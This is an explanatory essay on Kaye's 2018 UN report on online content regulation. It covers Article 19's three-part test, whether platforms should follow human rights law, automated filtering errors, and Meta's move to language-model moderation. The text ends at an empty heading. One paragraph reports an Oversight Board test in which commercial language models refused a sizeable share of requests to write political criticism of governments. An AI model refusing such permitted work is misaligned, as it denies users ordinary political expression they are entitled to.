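# David Kaye's 2018 UN report on online content regulation (A/HRC/38/35)

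## The report and the law it rests on

The *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) by David Kaye is a 20-page United Nations document, A/HRC/38/35, about who decides what people may post online and by what rules. Kaye, an American law professor, was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. He wrote it for the Human Rights Council, the UN's 47-State human rights body. It covers user-generated content, meaning the posts, comments, pictures and videos that people put on services such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Content moderation is the process by which companies decide whether this material meets their rules and what to do if it does not. Governments try to influence these decisions, sometimes through laws and sometimes through quiet requests.

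The report is dated 6 April 2018. Kaye released it at the end of May and presented it in Geneva on 19 June, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Hears Presentation of Reports* (2018). The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2018) described it as the first UN report on the regulation of user-generated content. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that had sent Kaye a submission, wrote that much of the report restates existing standards and that what is new is their application to the platforms' own moderation (*Response to David Kaye's report on platform content regulation*, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

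### Why the report binds nobody

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to follow one subject. The Council's *Manual of Operations of the Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2008) limits each expert to six years in a given post. The experts serve in a personal capacity, are not UN staff and draw no salary, though the UN pays their expenses. They also have immunity from legal process for what they say and write in the role. Kaye held the post from 2014 to 2020. He wrote the report under the Council's resolution 34/18, which extended the mandate for three years in 2017.

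A UN special rapporteur relies on persuasion. *Engaging U.N. Special Procedures to Advance Human Rights at Home* (Kayyali, Maalouf and colleagues, 2015), a guide for American campaigners, describes the main tools: letters to governments about alleged violations, visits to countries that invite the expert, and reports. It lists the lack of enforcement power among the system's limitations. Kaye told the Council that governments had responded to only 54 per cent of his mandate's letters.

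Kaye's recommendations do not legally bind governments or companies. The treaties he cites bind the States that ratified them, but his reading of the treaties is an expert opinion that a court or parliament may or may not find persuasive.

A report like this gains weight if States take it up, and a few showed interest during the debate on 20 June (UN Geneva, 2018). Latvia, speaking for a group of countries, agreed that companies should moderate content in line with human rights law. Botswana praised the idea of a social media council, an independent body to hear users' complaints, while Austria wanted to know more about it first. China replied that as a sovereign State it had the right to regulate the Internet. Russia rejected "absolute freedom of expression" online, although Kaye had not proposed it and the law he relies on allows restrictions. The United States had announced the night before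 that it was leaving the Council.

On 5 July the UN Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, a resolution on the same general subject, *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2018). It does not cite Kaye's report. The Council took note "with appreciation" of a different report, on the digital divide between men and women, and mentioned Kaye's mandate only in a reference to "previous relevant reports". The resolution does not address upload filters, content moderation or appeals against a company's decision. One line in the preamble comes close to Kaye's main recommendation to companies, recognising that international human rights law should guide private companies and form the basis of their policies.

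That line was new in 2018, as Global Partners Digital's *Some thoughts on the updated UN resolution on human rights* (2018) pointed out. It is hard to tell whether it came from Kaye, because Global Partners Digital and other groups also pressed their views during the negotiations. The resolution is not binding either, and a line in its preamble does not instruct anyone to act.

### What Kaye had to go on

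Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, announced the project in a concept note, *Content Regulation in the Digital Age* (2017), which invited written submissions from States, companies, civil society, academics and technical specialists. In the report, he counted replies from 21 States and 29 others. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, was the only company among the 29. A June addendum, the UN Human Rights Council's *Overview of Submissions Received in Preparation of A/HRC/38/35* (2018), lists 27 States. The six additional States presumably replied late, though neither document explains the difference.

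He also visited the headquarters of Facebook, GitHub, Google, Reddit, Twitter and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, and spoke with Microsoft, Yahoo's parent Oath and the messaging company Line. He hoped to visit Beijing, Moscow, Seoul and Tokyo but did not, so what he writes about the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent comes mainly from their published terms.

Regional consultations added to what Kaye had learned in Silicon Valley. He met civil society groups from South and Southeast Asia in Bangkok in October 2017, and spoke by video with groups from Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa early in 2018. On separate calls, African and Latin American participants said that platforms kept removing photographs of indigenous or tribal people as nudity. Participants from the Middle East said that hostile users got activists suspended from Twitter by having large numbers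 of automated accounts follow them. The participants inferred from outside the company that Twitter's system treated many fake followers as a sign of abuse.

This material is good evidence that certain problems existed in several regions, and of what companies' published rules contained. It cannot show how common the problems were, because Kaye had no sample of moderation decisions and no error rates, and the written evidence came from whoever chose to send it, including many organisations that campaign for free expression or digital rights. China, Germany and Kenya, whose rules he criticises, are not among the 27 States on the list. The UN Human Rights Council overview uses a submission from Access Now, a campaign group, to describe the German law.

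Kaye could not have avoided some of the gaps in his evidence, because the companies published very little about removals under their own rules, which is one of his complaints against them. But his footnotes cite public rules, blog posts and submissions instead of his conversations with company staff, so a reader cannot check what he learned on those visits. These gaps weaken his claims about what is typical more than his legal argument, which does not depend on how often moderators err. When he writes that few companies apply human rights principles in their operations, his footnote cites a submission from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and, for comparison, one from Yahoo.

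### Article 19 and the three-part test

The report's main legal basis is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 170 States had ratified when Kaye wrote. Under Article 19, States may never interfere with a person's right to hold an opinion. They may restrict expression, which includes seeking, receiving and imparting information in any medium and across borders, but only if they meet every condition in Article 19(3). Kaye sets out these conditions as a three-part test.

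- **Legality.** The restriction must be "provided by law". The State must adopt it through regular legal processes, and must word it precisely enough to separate lawful from unlawful expression and to limit officials' discretion. A secret rule fails outright. Independent judges should generally oversee the restriction.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The State must demonstrate that the restriction places the least burden on the right and that it actually protects, or is likely to protect, the interest at stake. Merely asserting the need is not enough. The State owes this demonstration when it passes the law and again when it restricts a particular piece of expression.
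- **Legitimacy.** The restriction must protect one of the interests that Article 19(3) names: other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health, or public morals. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, cautions that a restriction in the name of public morals should not derive exclusively from a single tradition.

Suppose a town bans loudspeakers within 100 metres of a hospital at night. The ban probably passes if the council published it, the noise keeps patients awake, and no milder measure would work. A ban covering the whole town at all hours would fail on necessity. A ban on "annoying" speech near the hospital would fail on legality, because nobody could tell in advance what it covered. If the real purpose is to protect the mayor from hecklers, even a clearly drafted ban fails on legitimacy.

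Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires States to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. An insult to a religious group may be hateful without inciting anyone to these things, in which case the duty to prohibit does not arise. Kaye, following the Human Rights Committee, adds that a law under Article 20(2) must still pass the three-part test. A government therefore cannot avoid the test by calling a vague ban on offensive speech a measure against hatred.

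### What a company owes

The Covenant is a treaty between States, and Facebook is not a party to it. To reach companies, Kaye turns to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council adopted in 2011. These are a non-binding standard of expected conduct for all businesses, wherever they operate. From them he draws six duties that a company should meet at a minimum:

1. Avoid causing or contributing to harm to human rights, and try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through its business relationships, even where it did not contribute to that harm.
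2. Commit itself publicly, at a high level, to respecting its users' human rights.
3. Carry out human rights due diligence, which means identifying, addressing and accounting for the actual and potential effects of its activities on human rights. This includes regular risk assessments, consultation with the people affected, and follow-up.
4. Where local law conflicts with human rights, look for ways to honour the rights "to the greatest extent possible".
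5. Keep reviewing its own efforts, and keep talking to affected groups and the public about them.
6. Provide remedies, including a complaints process that does not leave users feeling more powerless than before.

The Guiding Principles use "responsibility" for companies and reserve "obligation" for States, so the word "duties" can mislead. A State that breaches Article 19 violates a treaty, whereas a company that skips due diligence fails to meet an expectation that no court will enforce unless national law requires the same thing. The UN Human Rights Council made this distinction in its July resolution, which recalled that businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights, while the obligation and the primary responsibility lie with the State.

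Kaye asks companies to adopt the Guiding Principles because companies play such a large role in public life, but the principles remain voluntary. Emily Laidlaw, an academic who sent him a submission, warned that approaches based on corporate social responsibility typically lack the standards and compliance mechanisms to regulate speech credibly. The Danish Institute for Human Rights reported that the companies it studied saw their human rights commitments as protection against governments and did not apply them to their own treatment of users.

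States' duties offer a firmer, though indirect, way to apply human rights law to platforms. As Kaye notes, States must also ensure that private parties do not interfere with freedom of expression. CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression, argued in its submission that under the human rights system of the Americas a State could violate its own duty by letting platforms enforce their terms arbitrarily. But governments with this duty could also be tempted to tell platforms what to allow, and Kaye spends much of the report trying to explain how they should act without doing so.

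### Platform law

Kaye calls the private rules and practices by which companies govern speech "platform law". Users accept the terms of service when they join, and those terms give the company nearly complete discretion. When Kaye wrote, Baidu's user agreement let it delete content for any reason, and Twitter's terms let it close an account for no reason. Most companies did not tie their content rules to any body of national or international law. The rules resemble law in their effect, because they determine what very large numbers of people may say in public. Kaye found that they lacked the clarity, consistency, accountability and remedy that would let someone predict a decision or contest it.

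When a State demands a removal under its own law, the company usually blocks the post only in that country, but a post removed for breaking the company's terms of service usually disappears everywhere. An official who reports a post under those terms can therefore get a wider removal than a court order would bring, without involving a judge. OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression Online* (2018) documents footage of Kaye saying in Geneva that States were increasingly going directly to platforms in this way.

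Kaye first recommends that States repeal laws that criminalise or unduly restrict expression. States should restrict content only through an order from an independent court, should not punish platforms with disproportionate fines or prison terms, and should not require them to monitor or filter what users upload. They should not let government agencies or companies judge what is lawful, and they should publish the requests they make to platforms. Kaye still supports what he calls "smart" regulation, which makes companies disclose what they do and repair their mistakes without dictating which viewpoints they allow.

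Kaye says companies should use human rights law as the starting point for their rules, rather than their own interests or the varying laws of States. They should assess how their products and policies affect users' rights, and publish examples of their decisions to build up a kind of case law. He also wants them to answer to someone outside the company, and asks the whole industry to make a body such as a social media council a top priority.

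## Should company rules follow human rights law?

Kaye answers yes, and calls his proposal "human rights by default". He wants companies to write the standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy that bind States directly into their terms of service. He does not number the steps of his argument, but it has roughly five premises:

1. Companies govern a great deal of public speech, and they do it with vague private rules.
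2. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and this extends to the rules they write for users.
3. Neither national laws nor a company's idea of its "community" can supply the rules for a global platform.
4. Human rights law can supply them, because States already share it and it is flexible enough to let companies deal with abuse.
5. A company that follows human rights law can more easily refuse a government's demands for censorship.

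Conclusion: companies should start from human rights law and justify each restriction under it, instead of starting from their own discretion.

The argument depends mostly on the second and fourth premises. The fifth describes an extra benefit and could be dropped. The proposal has wide support among academics and campaigners. Douek, in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), found almost no strong dissent and wrote a sympathetic critique to fill the gap. Sander, who supports the proposal, builds on Kaye's report in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020) but warns against treating human rights as a panacea.

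### Twitter's rule on inciting fear

In 2018 Twitter prohibited "behavior that incites fear about a protected group". Kaye called this a subjective and unstable basis for moderation, though he did not apply the three-part test to it. Suppose a user writes that the refugees living in a local hotel steal from shops, and that parents should keep their children away from them.

If a parliament passed Twitter's rule on content that "incites fear" as a law, it would probably fail on legality, because nobody could tell in advance whether the post about the thefts was illegal. The wording leaves unclear whether it matters if the thefts happened, and whether the user must intend to cause fear or readers need only feel it. On a literal reading, all of Twitter's rules would fail, because Twitter cannot pass laws. But the UN Human Rights Committee has accepted that a norm can count as law if the public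 can read it and it is precise enough to follow, and Benesch (2020) argues in *But Facebook's Not a Country* that company rules can qualify on the same terms. Twitter's rule was public but not precise. The company could fix this by defining "incites fear" and publishing examples of posts that do and don't break the rule.

The rule does better on legitimacy. A State could say that it was protecting the refugees' rights or public order, and Twitter could certainly cite the refugees' rights. Benesch would also let companies act against severe disorder such as mass violence. Kaye took a stricter view in a 2019 report on online hate speech, which Douek quotes. He argued that companies cannot assess threats to public order as governments can, and should restrict hate speech on that ground only when a State legally orders it. Both Benesch and Kaye reject national security as a ground for a company's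 own decisions. Article 19(3) does not include keeping advertisers happy among its grounds for restricting speech, although that may well be a company's reason.

A company has options that a State usually lacks. Twitter could put a warning on the post, restrict it by age, stop it earning money or show it to fewer people. To meet the necessity test, it would therefore have to explain why it deleted the post when a milder measure might have worked. The legal scholar Evelyn Aswad tested Twitter's hate speech rules against Article 19 in *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online* (2018). Benesch reports that Aswad would also make a company check whether deleting posts achieves its aim or just moves the hostility to smaller platforms.

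The rule as written therefore fails, mainly on legality, but a narrower rule could pass. Aswad concluded that basing company speech codes on Article 19 would be feasible and desirable, though she wanted more discussion of how to translate the law. In *Twitter Rules analysis against international standards on freedom of expression*, the campaign group ARTICLE 19 found Twitter's rules as of August 2018 hard to follow and generally below international standards, particularly on hate speech and terrorism.

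Few people dispute the first premise. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told the US Congress in 2018 that someone who sat down to read the company's rules would not understand them. Facebook's public rules prohibited hate speech against groups such as women, while its internal rules allowed it against "subsets" such as female drivers. Companies have long argued that publishing their detailed manuals would help people evade the rules. Benesch counters that determined users can work out what is allowed anyway by testing posts from several accounts, and that if conduct the rules barely allow is unacceptable, the company should tighten the rules.

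However, a company could fix all this without human rights law. Douek points out that many legal systems require clear rules, a legitimate purpose and proportionate measures. A company could also write clear rules and still ban far more than a State could under Article 19.

### What respecting rights requires

Douek (2018) notes in *U.N. Special Rapporteur's Latest Report on Online Content Regulation* that the Guiding Principles have no legal force, whatever their moral appeal. This limits what Kaye can expect companies to do, but does not show that he is wrong about what they should do.

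A more damaging objection is that the Guiding Principles do not call for what Kaye wants. *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (Dvoskin, 2023) bases this objection partly on the Principles' history. In 2003 a UN sub-commission approved draft norms that would have given companies the same general human rights obligations as States. Several States and the business sector opposed the draft, and the parent commission refused to endorse it. John Ruggie, who later wrote the Guiding Principles, deliberately separated companies' responsibilities from those of States. He treated the human rights treaties as a list of rights that companies might harm, and did not intend companies to apply the treaties as rules.

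Under Ruggie's approach, a sportswear company should find out whether children are stitching its footballs, and Facebook should have found out how people were using it to spread hatred in Myanmar. But international law does not recognise a right to post on a privately owned site regardless of the owner's editorial policies. Dvoskin therefore asks which existing right a platform infringes when it deletes a lawful post. She adds that the Guiding Principles cover every business, so if they required companies to follow Article 19, that would absurdly include the *New York Times* and a hotel chain. Supporters sometimes answer that the principles let a company's size and circumstances affect how it meets its responsibility. Dvoskin replies that size affects how much effort a company should make, but not the rights themselves.

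Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, defends the newer reading. She argues that a company cannot respect a right without consulting the treaties and their authoritative interpretations to work out what the right contains. She also argues that States and companies may sometimes need to take the same measures, although their responsibilities differ. Both points seem right. They show that companies can use Article 19, and perhaps must consult it, but not that the Guiding Principles already require a platform to allow everything a State must allow.

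Kaye's argument is stronger when he bases it on companies' power. A company that controls so much public discussion ought to accept limits of this kind, whatever Ruggie intended. Dvoskin doesn't rule this argument out, since she accepts that Ruggie's interpretation is not necessarily the best one.

### Whose standard is it?

In a 2018 article, Douek explains that platforms that simply follow local law and local pressure may give in to censorship where the government is strong or the market valuable, and may neglect countries where the government is weak or the market small. For example, Sri Lanka's government struggled to get Facebook's attention about viral hate speech during ethnic violence until it blocked most social media in the country.

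The obvious alternative for American companies is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects some speech that other democracies restrict. The United States attached reservations to the Covenant so that international rules less protective of speech would not bind it, and lawyers trained in the First Amendment tradition wrote the big platforms' early policies. Douek answers that the platforms had already departed from that tradition, because they remove nudity and harassment that the US government could not ban. Aswad (2021), in *Taking Exception to Assessments of American Exceptionalism*, argues that UN standards protect more speech than people generally realize, but does not claim that they match American law completely. Douek's answer seems sufficient. If a platform applied Article 19 as strictly as a State must, it would have to leave up much of what it now removes.

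States may not all share the standard. Many have entered reservations to treaty provisions on free expression, and the treaties differ on which speech States must prohibit. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination requires States to punish all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, whether or not they incite anyone. A post claiming that one race is more intelligent than another could fall under that rule but outside Article 20(2) of the Covenant. Benesch thinks companies should follow the Covenant. The Guiding Principles refer businesses to it, and the committee that interprets the race convention has said that legality, proportionality and necessity should govern criminal punishment.

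Supporters also disagree about which sources count. Kaye has said that companies can learn from regional courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa, while Aswad would keep to UN instruments. Douek thinks regional law is valuable because it reflects local conditions, but she worries that companies will resolve the inconsistencies themselves. Companies make billions of decisions, while courts and UN committees move slowly.

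Yohannes Ayalew (2024), in *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation*, asks whether the standard is Western. He makes three complaints:

- The approach centres on the individual, whereas the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also protects peoples' rights and imposes duties to the community.
- Companies ignore African law. Meta's human rights policy lists UN and labour instruments and no African one.
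- Platforms invest too little in African languages, and do not even publish their rules in most of them.

The last two criticisms apply more to companies than to Kaye, who asked them to have cultural and linguistic expertise in every market where they operate. The first is more fundamental, because Article 19 begins with the individual. Ayalew wants moderators to weigh a post's effect on the community and the speaker's duties to it. This might make platforms take ethnic incitement in Ethiopia or Sudan more seriously, but it might also give them, or a government pressuring them, another broad reason to delete criticism. Ayalew accepts that his approach is still defined only in broad terms.

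### How much does the law decide?

Douek suggests testing whether human rights law constrains a platform by asking if consulting it would make the platform's lawyer feel compelled to adopt a policy that the company would not otherwise have adopted. It would not do so in easy cases, since Facebook should not need a treaty to know that inciting genocide is wrong. She argues that in many hard cases the law allows several answers, so the company can choose the one it already preferred.

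Much everyday moderation is hard to fit into human rights law. The law would protect most nudity, spam and bullying from State censorship, yet a platform that had to carry all of it could become unusable. Facebook alone removed 35.7 million pieces of adult nudity in the second quarter of 2020. Benesch is less concerned about this. She thinks companies do not all need the same rules, just as countries do not need the same laws, and that Article 19 mainly provides a process for justifying whatever rules companies choose.

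Kaye's treatment of hate speech shows the difficulty. In paragraph 28 he writes that the scale and complexity of the problem "may lead companies to restrict such expression" even without a clear link to harm. He then says that they should give their reasons and show that each removal or suspension is necessary and proportionate. But if a company cannot show a clear link to harm, it is unclear what the restriction is necessary for. The quoted passage could be a prediction about what companies will do, or it could be permission to restrict more speech than a State may. If it is permission, it is hard to reconcile with his demand that companies follow the same standards as States.

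The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, has quoted this passage when judging hateful posts that fall short of incitement. Dvoskin examines an April 2021 decision that shows how far the Board will let a company depart from the rules for States. Facebook had deleted a video of two adults dressed as Zwarte Piet, a figure from Dutch folklore traditionally portrayed in blackface. The Board said that under international law, a State could not impose a general ban on blackface, except where the speech met the conditions of Articles 19 and 20. But it found that Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities in adopting such a ban. The Board relied on experts who reported that blackface reinforces harmful stereotypes, can damage people's self-esteem and can contribute to intimidation. It treated their reports as evidence of "objective harm" rather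 than mere offence.

The decision is defensible, because deleting a video from Facebook is much milder than prosecuting the people in it. But if human rights law can support both a ban and the absence of one, a company can claim to follow it either way. Dvoskin finds that supporters of the proposal shift between two positions. When critics call the law too vague, supporters point to the large body of court decisions and UN interpretations. When critics object that those sources were written for States, supporters reply that companies need not follow them exactly. In Stanford Law School's *International Human Rights Law, Social Media, & Content Moderation*, a Board member acknowledged that the idea is easy to state but very hard to interpret.

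Di Stefano replies that all international law develops through interpretation. For example, interpreters have lowered the threshold for what counts as torture and increased the protection of gay and transgender people. She sees the awkward fit between human rights law and companies as a sign that the law is changing. This is a fair answer to the objection that vagueness disqualifies a body of law, but it does less to address Douek's worry that companies will use the vocabulary of human rights to gain legitimacy with little effort, and that the enormous number of decisions they make could influence the law itself.

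Dvoskin also objects that the Board and the companies' human rights staff can present a contested policy choice as something already in the law. In her view, users then lose the chance to argue about it, because the experts claim to know the public interest in advance. She acknowledges that Kaye asked companies to consult users and civil society, particularly in the global South, but thinks such consultation only refines the details and leaves the experts' framework in place. She may be right, but before 2018 company staff were making the same choices with less explanation. A published decision like the one on Zwarte Piet at least gives outsiders reasoning they can challenge.

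### Saying no to governments

Two arguments support the fifth premise. A government can tell a company to change its own rules, but a company that cites the Covenant when refusing a request can say that the government is breaking a treaty commitment. Kaye also expects narrower rules to be harder for officials to exploit. An official who wants criticism removed can easily report it under a vague ban on "extremism", but would find that harder under a rule that required incitement to violence.

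In 2020 Thailand's government ordered Facebook to block a group with a million members that criticised the king, which Thai law forbids. Facebook blocked the group, then said it would challenge the order, citing human rights law. Douek treats this as an example of the law's value. The law gave Facebook a public argument, but it did not protect the group's users in the meantime. Benesch also expects such arguments to have limited effect, though she notes that some governments respond to shame, and that leaders who depend on Facebook to reach voters would find it difficult to ban.

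The condition is that companies must "play by similar rules" themselves. A platform that deletes lawful speech whenever it suits the business will be less convincing when it cites Article 19 to a government.

### What the companies did

Two prominent statements followed within about ten weeks of the report's release. In August 2018 Richard Allan, Facebook's vice president of policy, wrote in *Hard Questions* that human rights law did not bind Facebook but that the company looked to Article 19 for guidance. He did not mention Kaye, so this may not have been a reply to the report. He said that Facebook used the same test of whether a restriction is necessary to prevent harm, but he also listed "other factors" that could override free expression, so the test was looser than he made it sound.

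Dorsey tweeted on 10 August that Twitter's values had to be rooted in human rights law. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that he was responding to a *New York Times* opinion piece that criticised Twitter for not banning the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Kaye's report may have influenced both men, but neither statement shows that it did.

Facebook's later steps were closer to Kaye's recommendations, though again this does not prove that he caused them. In 2019 the company said it took account of international human rights standards when weighing the public interest in a post. But according to Douek, researchers who observed the company writing its rules did not see staff refer to concrete human rights norms. In March 2021 Facebook (now Meta) adopted a corporate human rights policy. In the text Ayalew quotes, the company commits to respecting human rights as set out in the Guiding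 Principles and names the Covenant among its sources. This is close to the public commitment Kaye wanted, but weaker than a promise to write every content rule to Article 19's standard.

Twitter, by contrast, shows that a company's voluntary commitment to human rights can end when its owner changes. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 (he later renamed it X), he laid off nearly half the staff, including the entire human rights team, as Human Rights Watch's *Musk Chaos Raises Serious Rights Concerns Over Twitter* (2022) recorded.

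Companies that maintained their human rights commitments did not necessarily align their rules with human rights law. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023) examined the hate speech policies of eight platforms, most of which had committed to the Guiding Principles. It found that the policies had expanded far beyond the incitement that Article 20(2) requires States to prohibit, and that many were too vague to meet the legality requirement. Article 19 allows other restrictions that pass the three-part test, so going beyond Article 20(2) is not in itself a breach. The vagueness is harder to excuse, because Kaye had criticized vague company rules five years earlier.

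In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Human rights law does not forbid a company to permit more speech, and some of the old rules may have restricted more speech than Article 19 allows. But under the Guiding Principles, a company should examine how a change like this could harm people before making it. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta because it saw no evidence of such a human rights assessment.

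## Automated filtering and what States may require

Users post far more than people could check, so the largest platforms use software to find posts that may break their rules. When Kaye wrote, companies used this software mainly to flag posts for human moderators, and sometimes to remove them. He says companies should audit the software and keep skilled people reviewing what it flags. Separately, he argues that States should not pass laws that force companies to monitor or filter what users upload.

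### How the tools work

A keyword filter searches posts for words on a list. It is inexpensive to run and easy to understand, but a filter for "kill" catches news reports and jokes as well as threats. Users also learn to avoid listed words. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) mentions people who write "unalive" when they mean death, and anti-vaccine groups on Facebook that call themselves "dinner parties".

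Hash matching finds copies of images and videos that someone has already judged:

1. A person decides that a file is forbidden.
2. Software converts the file into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint.
3. The company adds the hash to a list, which it may share with other companies.
4. When a user uploads a file, the software computes its hash and compares it with the list.
5. If the two match, the company blocks the file, removes it or sends it to a moderator.

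Some systems also recognise copies that a user has cropped or resized. None of this involves working out what the file means.

A language classifier can assess a post that nobody has seen before. Engineers train it on posts that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, and it scores each new post by how likely the post is to break a rule. The company chooses the threshold score at which it will act. A lower threshold catches more forbidden posts but also more permitted ones.

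Classifiers can pick up prejudices from their training data. Kaye's *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2018), his later report to the UN General Assembly on artificial intelligence, gives the example of Instagram's DeepText. DeepText treated "Mexican" as a slur because its data associated the word with "illegal".

A company can run any of these tools after a post appears or during upload, when they can block the post before anyone sees it. Companies already scanned music and video uploads for copyright infringement, and Kaye worried that governments wanted to extend the practice to terrorism and other subjects.

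### Child abuse images and footage from Syria

Hash matching suits known images of child sexual abuse because such an image is illegal regardless of who posts it or what they write beside it. Once a person has correctly judged an image, that judgment applies to almost every copy.

Kaye concludes, however, that hash matching is hard to apply to "extremist" material without clear rules or human evaluation. In its 2018 response to his report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, quoted a news headline about YouTube repeatedly deleting evidence of chemical weapon attacks in Syria. Suppose a video shows the victims of such an attack. An armed group might post it to frighten people, a resident might post it as evidence, and a broadcaster might use it in a news report. All three files could have the same hash. The title and description might help a classifier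 tell them apart, but a resident uploading in a hurry may not write either.

The headline alone does not show which tool flagged the Syrian videos. Human moderators also delete evidence, but automation can delete it much faster. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch, which said in a 2020 report that nobody could know how much potential evidence of serious crimes was disappearing. If YouTube deletes a video a day after it appears, an investigator may already have saved a copy, but nobody can save a copy from YouTube if a filter blocks the upload.

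### Why an accurate filter can be mostly wrong

Suppose users upload 10 million posts, of which 0.1 per cent are forbidden, and a filter catches 99 per cent of the forbidden posts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Posts uploaded | Posts the filter blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forbidden | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Permitted | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,800 |

The filter misses only 100 forbidden posts, but about 91 per cent of the posts it blocks are permitted. Permitted posts outnumber forbidden ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If 10 per cent of uploads were forbidden, only about 8 per cent of the posts the filter blocked would be permitted. Filters are therefore better suited to common material such as spam than to rare material such as terrorist propaganda.

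Human review could save the permitted posts, but at one minute per post, moderators would need 1,830 hours to review all 109,800.

Real systems have made errors on this scale. According to EFF, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. This presumably means that 77 per cent of the deletions were wrong, not that Meta deleted 77 per cent of all nonviolent Arabic posts. If so, the figure is lower than the one in the example above, and a filter that sounds very accurate could produce it.

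### What companies should do

Kaye asks companies to audit their moderation technology rigorously and to develop it with input from users and civil society. He also wants them to treat human review as a profession, with labour protections for moderators. According to his General Assembly report, adding a human may not be enough, because people tend to defer to a machine's decision, which they assume is objective. When a company faces few consequences for removing too much, its systems are also likely to err towards removal.

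Companies objected that audits would expose proprietary technology. Kaye suggested they could give their algorithms to outside experts who agreed to keep them confidential, or give regulators confidential access, as makers of gambling machines do in Australia and New Zealand. He accepted that these schemes might be hard to carry out. Auditing results would avoid some of the problem, because an auditor can check a sample of removals without reading any code.

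The Oversight Board's Colombian police cartoon case shows what such an audit might catch. A human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks, which Meta uses to find and act on copies of content it has already judged. The system then removed the cartoon from many users' posts. The Board found that 98 per cent of the 215 users who appealed had won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

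The 98 per cent figure covers a single image and only the users who appealed, so it is not an error rate for Meta's moderation, or even for its banks. But it shows that human review helps little if it comes at the wrong point. A person made the original mistake, the software repeated it, and other people corrected it post by post without correcting the bank. Requiring a check of the bank after a run of successful appeals would have taken Meta very little effort.

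Companies can also fix a classifier once they know what is wrong. In an early case, Instagram's nudity classifier removed a Brazilian post that showed symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allowed such images and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top. After the Board complained, Meta improved the system's ability to recognise text and other context. Over 30 days in early 2023, 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed went to human reviewers instead, partly because of this change.

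A crisis can undo such improvements. After the October 2023 attack on Israel, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza. The Board found that this led Meta to remove a lot of content that broke no rules. In one case, Meta removed a video from Al-Shifa Hospital and decided the user's appeal based on a classifier's score, without any human involvement. Meta had reason to fear missing violent posts during a war, but wrongly deleting footage also mattered more than usual then.

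### Have language models solved the problem?

Meta has since begun to replace many of its human reviewers with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on outside moderators. Citing the *Financial Times*, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reported that Meta had already moved roughly half of human moderation requests to language models. Meta planned to move more than 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year.

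Meta says that in its tests these systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules, and found 10 per cent more actual violations. But employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts they should have left up (summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both sides have an interest in how well the systems are thought to work, since Meta could save money by using them and employees could lose their jobs.

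Both accounts could be true. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes, a 13 per cent reduction would leave 87. An average can also improve while results in a particular language get worse. In 2024 the Oversight Board warned companies not to judge their models on English tests alone, or on combined scores in which English counts for too much. Meta's two percentages do not show the underlying error rate or the results for each language.

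The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten commercial models would write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive ones, even though the Board sent the requests from Australia. A model that often refuses to write such criticism might also be more likely to remove it when used to moderate content, but the Board did not test moderation.

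One of the limits that Kaye described in 2018 is now out of date. He wrote that algorithms could not evaluate cultural context or detect irony, and language models can often do both. The others have held up better:

- **Missing facts.** A model may understand every word of a post and still not know whether the person who uploaded a video was a witness or a member of an armed group.
- **Uneven performance.** The employees' complaints suggest that languages other than English still get worse moderation, though they do not measure the gap.
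- **Inherited errors.** Meta's models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, so they may learn the reviewers' mistakes.
- **Opacity.** The Oversight Board cautions that the reasons a model gives for its output do not reliably explain its behaviour. A fluent explanation for a removal may therefore mislead the user.

Better models lower the error rate, but on a platform with billions of posts even a very low rate still affects many people. Kaye's case for audits is therefore at least as strong as it was in 2018. His case for human review now depends more on people's ability to find out things a model cannot, and less on their reading posts better than a model does.

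### Should the law require filters?

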